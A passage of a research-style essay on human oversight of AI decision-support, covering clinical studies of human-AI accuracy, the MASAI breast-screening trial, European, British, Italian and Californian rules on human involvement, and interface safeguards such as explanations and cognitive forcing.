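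Newer models are stronger. Greengrass cites experiments by Brodeur and colleagues in which an advanced language model outperformed physicians on several tests of diagnosis and treatment decisions, including second opinions on emergency department cases. But Greengrass also cites randomised studies in which a strong model did not necessarily improve the decisions of the doctors who used it.

### Dialogue and pooled judgement

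Results are more encouraging when people can converse with the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people got 55.5% right, the language model GPT-4o got 71%, and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, the researchers estimated that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

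They could not have done this just by copying. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, perhaps because discussing a problem helped them see where their own reasoning or the model's had gone wrong.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received advice and explanations from an AI but could not reply. Almost all of their gain came from accepting the AI's correct answers. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. Most decision-support software gives one-way advice like this, including the systems that mark polyps and those that mark suspicious areas on mammograms.

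People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but at least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with AI was unrelated to how well they worked alone. A hospital's best unaided diagnosticians may therefore not be the best at catching the software's errors.

These results may not carry over to much more accurate systems. When a model is right 71% of the time, people have 29 errors to correct in every 100 cases. When it is right 99% of the time, they have only one, and they risk wrongly overruling the other 99 answers. To improve on such a model, people would have to overrule it very rarely and almost always with good reason.

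People can also contribute without making the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined several humans and AI models were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI, because humans and AI made different kinds of error, which tended to cancel out. A doctor whose diagnosis was one vote among several in such a group would improve the result but could not control it.

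### Sharing the work in breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can improve professionals' results comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In AI-supported screening, software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

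Sánchez sets out the results:

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial in which radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The trial also measured interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Finding more cancers at screening is of little use if the dangerous ones still appear later. The interval cancer rate with AI was non-inferior, meaning that the trial ruled out its being worse by more than a margin set in advance. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could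 be due to chance.

The trial did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers probably mattered, because most were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. In November 2026, England began a larger trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

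The MASAI trial is good evidence for adding AI to a team of radiologists. But no group of women had their mammograms read by software alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists contributed beyond what the AI would have achieved by itself. The trial does show that the software could replace the second radiologist for most examinations.

The remaining radiologist probably still mattered. In the study of different versions of the software, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the proportion was similar in Sweden, about one cancer in eight was among the examinations that only one radiologist read. These cancers might have been missed if those examinations had been left to the software. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, which would leave about one cancer in 15 to the single radiologist. As the software improves, the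 radiologist will have fewer such cancers to find, and it will be harder to justify paying somebody to look for them.

### The argument for removing the human

The evidence that people often make a better system worse supports an argument against human control:

1. On a certain task, the system alone makes better decisions than the professional alone.
2. A professional who can overrule the system makes its decisions worse on average.
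3. Removing the professional would sacrifice nothing important enough to outweigh the better decisions.
4. Therefore, the institution should let the system decide without the professional.

Philosophers have made a similar argument about what individuals should believe. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls it the "track-record" argument. If an authority is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often by replacing your own reasons with its verdict. Giving your own opinion some weight will sometimes lead you to the worse answer.

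Some institutions could already act on this argument. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease, without a specialist checking its results. The system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the FDA. If a patient would have to wait months for a specialist, requiring one to check the result could do more harm than good.

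A fair test of whether the system is better must cover the whole task. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 on cases that clinicians had prepared, but a doctor in a clinic must also decide what to ask the patient and which answers to believe. A system could outperform doctors on prepared cases and still do worse than they would with a confused patient who leaves out the most important symptom. Systems need to be tested in clinics to find out whether this happens.

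The premise about overruling also doesn't follow from the one about accuracy, because a doctor who is usually less accurate than the system can still improve its results by overruling it only when there is strong evidence of an error. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages suggest that people seldom manage this, but an institution would need to check whether its own staff do. If staff introduced more errors than they corrected, the institution could try giving them a different role, such as talking to patients or handling particular kinds of case, before removing them altogether.

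### Unusual cases

A system that is better on average may be much worse on cases unlike those it learned from. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients, 100 of them unusual in some way.

| | Right on 900 ordinary cases | Right on 100 unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 855 (95%) | 40 (40%) | 895 |
| Doctor alone | 765 (85%) | 70 (70%) | 835 |
| System for ordinary cases, doctor for unusual ones | 855 | 70 | 925 |

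The doctor is worse overall, but the hospital gets its best results when the doctor handles the unusual cases. The doctor does not need to be very good at recognising them, because each ordinary case taken over by mistake reduces the number of right answers by only 0.1 on average. The doctor would have to take over 300 ordinary cases to cancel the benefit of 30 right answers.

This reply depends on doctors taking over the unusual cases and still having the skill to handle them. In the experiment on cases where the model had low confidence, people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. The reply is also weaker if newer systems do better on unusual cases, or can recognise them and refer them to a doctor. It supports giving a human some of the cases, but doesn't show that a human should approve all of them.

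### Values, preferences and legitimacy

Deciding what to do takes more than better predictions. A system might correctly predict that surgery gives a patient the best chance of living another five years, but the patient might prefer to avoid months of recovery and spend that time at home. Sánchez suggests that doctors can draw out preferences that patients have not put into words, but presents this as a proposition that researchers have not tested by direct comparison.

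Patients' preferences are a good reason to keep a human in decisions about treatment, but a much weaker reason to let a radiologist overrule software about whether a scan shows a tumour, since patients generally want the most accurate answer. Even in treatment decisions, these preferences do not always justify giving the doctor the last word. A patient who has a reliable diagnosis and understands the options could make the choice, and the doctor might impose different values.

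Legitimacy is another reason to involve a human, and it does not depend on accuracy. A defendant may reasonably object to a prison sentence that no judge has considered, even if a system would sentence more consistently. On this view, the state owes the defendant a decision by someone who has the authority to make it, can hear objections and can answer for the result. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that full automation may be impossible for legal or ethical reasons. In such cases, comparing the human-AI combination with the human alone is more useful than comparing it with the AI alone.

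A judge who approves every recommendation without thinking gives the defendant none of this. Douer and Meyer warn that institutions may include humans merely to satisfy regulators, with no real benefit to the system's performance. The argument from legitimacy therefore requires a person who has enough time and information to reach a different decision. Giving someone that power may make decisions less accurate. That loss could be acceptable in criminal sentencing, but it is much harder to justify in reading mammograms, where it would mean missed cancers.

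### Reasons to distrust the system

Lange rejects the track-record argument partly because people may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. Lange's alternative is that users should normally defer to a more reliable system, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
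- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or another AI that is about as reliable disagrees with it.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

A doctor might know that the developers never tested the software on children, or that the patient has just returned from a country where malaria is common. The doctor can see that these facts matter without being better than the system at diagnosis. The human's job then becomes checking whether the system's good record applies to the patient, instead of repeating the system's work.

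The last of Lange's conditions is easy to abuse. A doctor can nearly always think of a factor the system might not have included, and the weaker students in Douer and Meyer's experiment lost accuracy by giving their own impressions too much weight. Hospitals could guard against this by asking doctors to record why they overruled the system and later checking how often they were right.

Individual users may also struggle to notice that a system is unreliable. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using. Researchers who tested it independently compared patients who developed sepsis with patients who did not. The model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score in only about 63% of these pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%. Routine use had not revealed the problem, probably because a doctor sees too few cases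 to distinguish a poor model from bad luck. A statistician who compared thousands of predictions with what happened to the patients could detect it, and might do more for patients' safety than the doctors who respond to each alert. Yet the statistician would score zero on Douer and Meyer's measure until the hospital changed or withdrew the model.

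## What the law requires of human involvement

Legislators in Europe and the United States increasingly require a human to take part in decisions that affect people's lives. These rules are meant to ensure careful judgement, but they may ensure only that someone signs the decision. An inspector can easily check for a signature, but not whether the signer thought about the decision or could have judged it well alone.

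### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers the use of personal data, with or without AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing somebody a loan or a state benefit would normally have such an effect.

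AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to a machine if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a machine decides under a contract or with consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, express their view and contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where the person must explicitly consent or a law must permit the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

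The word "solely" makes the rule easy to evade. Suppose a lender's software rejects 1,000 applications a day, and one employee confirms them in batches without opening any. If this counted as human involvement, the ban in Article 22 would not apply, and the applicants would lose their right to demand human intervention.

The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in 2018 guidelines, which say an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying computer-generated profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement.

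This reading requires some attention, because nobody can consider the data without looking at it. But it can leave people with less protection when review is weak but genuine than when there is no review at all. If a hurried official with real power to change the result skims an application for a minute, the applicant may have no rights under Article 22, while an applicant whom a machine rejects outright can often insist on human intervention and contest the decision.

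Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making automated decisions easier, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft from the member states appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament will probably not settle its own until February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so the existing article still applies in December 2026.

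### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in court as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

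The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. A bank could say its employee had made the decision, while SCHUFA said it had only calculated a number. The applicant would then have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

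The judgment could matter for medicine. If European doctors relied on a risk score as heavily as some American doctors may rely on NarxCare's opioid scores, the score's maker could struggle to argue that only the doctors had made a decision. But the Court ruled on credit contracts, so applying its reasoning to treatment would extend it.

The Court did not say how often people must follow a score to count as "drawing strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, because careful reviewers also seldom change the results of very accurate software. The judgment mainly gives the applicant rights against the company that calculates the score, and it does not oblige a bank's employees to look more closely at scores.

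### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out more detailed conditions for real involvement than the 2018 guidelines, though the EDPS did not intend it as an interpretation of the law. It takes four necessary conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues:

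- The system gives the reviewer a means to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate its output.
- The reviewer has real freedom to override it when appropriate.
- The reviewer has "fitting intentions", such as trying to make the decisions fair.

The EDPS adds that employers should provide enough time, training and decent working conditions, and that some tasks require expertise in the field. Employees must also be able to override the system without fearing punishment. These additions cover most of what Palazzani's list omits.

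The condition about intentions is unusual, but the EDPS gives evidence that it matters. The European Commission's research service ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from AI. The professionals were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials were supposed to check computer-generated debt notices to people on benefits. Many approved them without proper review, partly because managers set targets for the number of notices. Regulators can inspect such targets even though they cannot inspect intentions.

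For the EDPS, oversight is "meaningful" only if active involvement improves the quality of decisions. This is stricter than requiring reviewers to be attentive, because a diligent reviewer would still fail if they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. People often failed in this way in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. An authority applying the definition would need to compare results with and without the reviewer, and few organisations collect such data.

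The EDPS also recommends a "presumption of automation" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as if it decided alone and add effective oversight. This would spare a patient or job seeker from having to prove what a reviewer was thinking, which they could rarely do.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the use of personal data to predict or evaluate things about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

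The Act adopts the critics' word, "meaningful", but does not list authority, competence, time or information as requirements, so courts and the regulator will have to supply them. The Act also makes automation easier. Since February 2026, British organisations have generally been free to automate significant decisions that do not use sensitive data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The test of meaningful involvement matters more to a hospital than to a lender because health data remains under tighter restrictions. A lender that fails the test must offer these safeguards, but a hospital that fails it may be unable to make the decision lawfully.

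### The EU AI Act after the delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, recruitment, lending, public benefits and courts. Three of its articles directly concern the person who works with the system.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. They now only have to take measures to support AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators thought the stricter duty was too burdensome, particularly for small companies.

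Article 4 of the EU AI Act concerns AI literacy, which is knowledge about AI. A hospital could probably comply by offering its endoscopists a suitable course on polyp-detection software, even if they learned little from it. The article does not require anyone to maintain the ability to find polyps without the software.

Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must make it possible for people to oversee a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

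- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of possible automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 mentions automation bias explicitly, so the legislators knew about the worry over attention. But the article only requires that people can remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not be enough. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty of awareness is hard to enforce. For example, a provider can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans they are expected to read in an hour.

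Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. The article also requires that these people have the necessary support. It does not mention time, though a court might decide that an overworked reviewer lacks support. Article 26 is the closest the Act comes to protecting skill, but it requires competence only for oversight, so a hospital could argue that its doctors are competent to supervise the software even if they can no longer do the work themselves.

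Checking compliance will be difficult too. An inspector can see whether a system has a stop button, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily show whether oversight is effective. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Even then, an inspector would find it easier to check that two people signed off than that each made an independent judgement.

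The Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, for all AI systems | February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

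In December 2026, a European hospital must support its staff's AI literacy, but the AI Act does not yet require it to appoint a competent person to oversee its diagnostic software.

The rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged diagnostic system for years after 2028 without either duty applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The European Union has also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product laws give equal protection. The Commission may then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products, including Article 14.

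### Italy reserves the decision

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 is the law that comes closest to addressing the worry the Italian Committee for Bioethics raised in 2020. It came into force in October 2025 and covers several professions. Under Article 7, AI systems in healthcare support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but the decision always belongs to members of the medical profession. Patients have a right to know when AI is in use, and the systems must be reliable and regularly checked.

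This establishes who has the authority to decide and would stop a hospital from formally handing a diagnosis to software, but it does not ensure that the doctor exercises that authority. Article 7 is based on the assumption that support leaves the decision intact, which critics of technological delegation doubt. It sets no requirement for time, attention or independent examination. A doctor could satisfy the wording by approving every diagnosis unread, although this might still breach other laws or professional duties.

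Article 13 is more demanding. In the "intellectual professions", such as law, AI may be used only for instrumental and supporting activities, and the professional's own intellectual work must predominate. Professionals must also tell clients clearly which AI systems they use. The predominance requirement resembles Palazzani's demand for a human contribution, but the law does not specify how to measure predominance. If software drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer spends an hour finding one dangerous clause, a court that counted words would find that the software's work predominated, while one that considered judgement might find that the lawyer's did.

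Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision about interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. This is better protection than reserving only the final ruling, because a judge who wrote the ruling but adopted a machine's assessment of the witnesses would have delegated a decision that the law reserves. However, nobody else may be able to tell whether the judge assessed the evidence or agreed with a persuasive summary.

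In public administration, Article 14 of the Italian law leaves the decision to the official, who remains solely responsible for the result. This prevents an agency from blaming the computer, but an official with too little time could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had little control over. The law also requires public bodies to adopt training and organisational measures, which could reduce that danger if they are adequate. None of these articles requires professionals to practise without AI.

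### Job-centre clerks in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The group determined how much help they could get. Clerks could formally change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

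The EDPS gives reasons to doubt that the clerks made few changes because the algorithm was usually right. The clerks had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the result. The system presented its output in ways that made it hard to judge. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The clerks therefore lacked time, competence, information and authority, and asking them to be more vigilant would not have fixed any of these problems.

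Under the 2018 guidelines, a clerk in this position would probably not count as real human involvement. But Article 22 lets a national law authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, and Polish law required the profiling. A regulator could still have found the safeguards inadequate. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did rule against the system in 2018, but on the ground that parliament, rather than a minister's regulation, should have set out which data the job centres could collect.

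### Cigna's doctors and California's law

The American case involved people with far more training and authority. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, using internal documents, that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the diagnosis was not one that Cigna accepted for the test or treatment, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

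Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody went without care. ProPublica did not establish how many denials were wrong, and simple rules may have got most of them right. But even a correct denial does not reflect a doctor's judgement if the doctor never opened the patient's file.

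Reviewing each case properly would have been expensive. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one doctor's time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which would occupy more than 70 full-time doctors for the two months. This gives an employer a strong reason to have doctors sign denials without reviewing them properly.

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any algorithm or software tool and applies to reviews both before and after treatment, so neither of Cigna's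 replies would be a defence. Because it is a state law, it does not cover many employers that insure their own workers.

The California law is unusually good at making reviewers pay attention because it specifies what they must consider. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a case could not plausibly claim to have considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time, so a doctor who spends 30 seconds looking for reasons to agree with the software would be harder to catch. The law also lets software approve claims without a doctor, so doctors can focus on the decisions most likely to harm patients.

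### How the rules would treat both cases

The rules would lead to different results if they were applied to both cases regardless of country and date. The AI Act might cover neither case, even after its oversight duties begin to apply, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Cigna described its tool as simple sorting, and the Polish system awarded points for answers to a questionnaire. People can defer to a simple tool as readily as to a sophisticated one, so the GDPR and the California law have the advantage of not depending on whether software counts as AI.

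| Rule | Polish clerks | Cigna's doctors | What the rule secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably solely automated, but a statute could authorise it | Probably solely automated, with narrow exceptions because the data concern health | Some attention, if authorities enforce the 2018 guidelines |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably no meaningful involvement | Probably no meaningful involvement | Some attention, or a chance to contest the decision afterwards |
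| AI Act, Article 4 | Covered only if the software counts as AI | Covered only if the software counts as AI | Knowledge about AI, but not skill at the task |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A breach if the software counts as AI, because the clerks lacked training and authority | Possibly outside the listed high-risk uses | Authority and competence to oversee, with awareness of bias but no guarantee of attention |
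| Italy's Law 132 | The clerk remains solely responsible | The doctor formally decides, but little intellectual work goes into each denial | Mostly a signature, except where professional work must predominate |
| California's law | Outside its subject | A breach | Attention to the patient's file, from a qualified person |

A right to contest decisions helps only people who use it. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal against such denials. If that estimate was right, even a careful appeals process would have left about 95% of the software's denials in place.

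The law protects skill least. The California law requires a licence and competence in the clinical issue, and Article 26 of the AI Act will require competence and training, but neither requires regular tests of unassisted performance. A doctor who qualified 20 years ago and has since lost the ability to judge a case without software could still hold the licence, attend AI training and read the file before signing.

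## Safeguards during the decision

A law can put a qualified person in charge of a decision, but hospitals and software designers have to find ways to make that person think about it. Most of their proposals change what a professional sees, or when. Nearly all of them take time, and a radiologist with 100 scans to read in a fixed shift has none to spare.

### Explanations of the output

Explanations are meant to stop people following wrong advice. A radiologist who can see why the software flagged a possible cancer should notice when the reason is bad. Image software often colours the areas that most influenced its result, while a language model usually writes a rationale.

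Explanations of AI advice have had disappointing results in tests with professionals. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses a study of clinicians judging possible melanomas, a type of skin cancer. AI support improved their results by 8.4 percentage points without explanations and 7.1 points with them, and the clinicians did not outperform the AI alone in either case.

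The software often computes the explanation separately, after making its prediction, so the coloured area may have had little to do with the result. Sánchez points out that such explanations can change when the image changes slightly, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

Checking advice also takes effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. A coloured area shows a radiologist where to look, but they must still judge whether the tissue is cancerous, which was the original task. An explanation can therefore make software seem competent without making its errors easier to spot. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

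Explanations are also little help against errors of omission. When polyp-detection software marks nothing, there is usually no explanation to read.

### Letting doctors challenge the reasoning

The bioethics committees of Portugal, Spain and Italy want doctors to have enough information and suitable tools to challenge both a recommendation and the assumptions behind it, rather than just an explanation. Under this "human-in-the-reasoning" approach, the amount of detail depends on the clinical risk. For example, software that flags a possible heart attack could list the findings for and against it, warn that no earlier heart tracing is available for comparison, and let the doctor correct a wrong fact to see whether the diagnosis changes.

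How well this works depends on the kind of system. Greengrass distinguishes a system that a doctor can inspect directly, such as a clinical score whose points anyone can add up, from an opaque one that generates a rationale. Adding up the points is part of checking the score, whereas a generated rationale is another output the doctor has to check. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that the reasoning a language model writes out can systematically misrepresent what produced its answer.

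This weakens the committees' view that the law could expect doctors to spot a machine's errors as they would a colleague's. The doctor might find no fault in the machine's rationale even though it played no part in producing the result. A rationale can still contain facts that the doctor can check against the patient's records, and that may be its main value.

Drawing on work by Zhang and colleagues, Greengrass also argues that errors should be easy to detect and correct, and that a wrong suggestion should never be enough by itself to trigger a serious action. A hospital could, for instance, require a biopsy before cancer surgery whatever the software suggests, so that the safeguard does not depend on the doctor noticing an error.

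The committees support their approach with argument rather than experiments. It could also be slow, since a radiologist who spent 30 seconds examining the reasoning behind each of 100 results would need an extra 50 minutes.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A doctor who sees the software's answer first may never form an independent opinion. In a human-first workflow, the doctor studies the case and records a judgement, then sees the advice and decides whether to revise that judgement. The hospital can later compare the two answers to see whether the advice helped.

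*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for 46 physicians. Their accuracy was 70.8% unaided and 82.6% with a language model, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 64% of the time.

That comparison does not show whether it is better to give an opinion before or after seeing the advice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on difficult written cases, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians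 who gave their own opinion first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

The trial was a weak test of protection against bad advice, because the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors. But it did reveal a drawback of having physicians answer first, which is that their answers seemed to influence the AI's. Physicians in the human-first group pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first.

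Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found the same weakness in many newer models. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When the clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. GPT-4o's inclusion rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

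If the software merely repeats a doctor's own answer, the doctor could easily mistake this for independent confirmation. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. The obvious remedy is to have the software analyse the case without access to the doctor's answer, then compare the two.

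For the radiologist with 100 scans, the extra time depends on how often the software's answer appears. Suppose the scans are mammograms and the shift allows 112 minutes, or 67 seconds for each. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI assistance added 14 seconds to one radiologist's median reading time and 15 seconds to another's. If reviewing the software's answer after every mammogram also took 15 seconds, the 100 scans would take 137 minutes, and the radiologist would finish only about 82 of them in the shift.

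*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a version used in German screening centres that requires much less work. The radiologist reads the mammogram first. An alert appears only if the radiologist judges the mammogram unsuspicious and the software classifies it as highly suspicious. The software then marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion.

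Among 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with the software, this "safety net" produced 2,233 alerts, or fewer than one per 100 women. Examinations that triggered an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the software had not classified, so the alerts would add about a minute of reading time per 100 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

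Overall, after adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. The study also does not show whether knowing about the safety net made them read less carefully.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own judgement first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation.

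Researchers still cite the best-known experiment as evidence that forcing reduces over-reliance, but it tested lay people rather than professionals. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed results from 199 online volunteers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some volunteers saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer alone first and then revise.

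| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%, but volunteers subjected to it still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It made almost no difference to the overall score, so it must have lowered their score when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those questions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing makes people rely less on both correct and incorrect advice.

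Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its errors do. If the same gains and losses applied to a system that was right 99% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly five percentage points.

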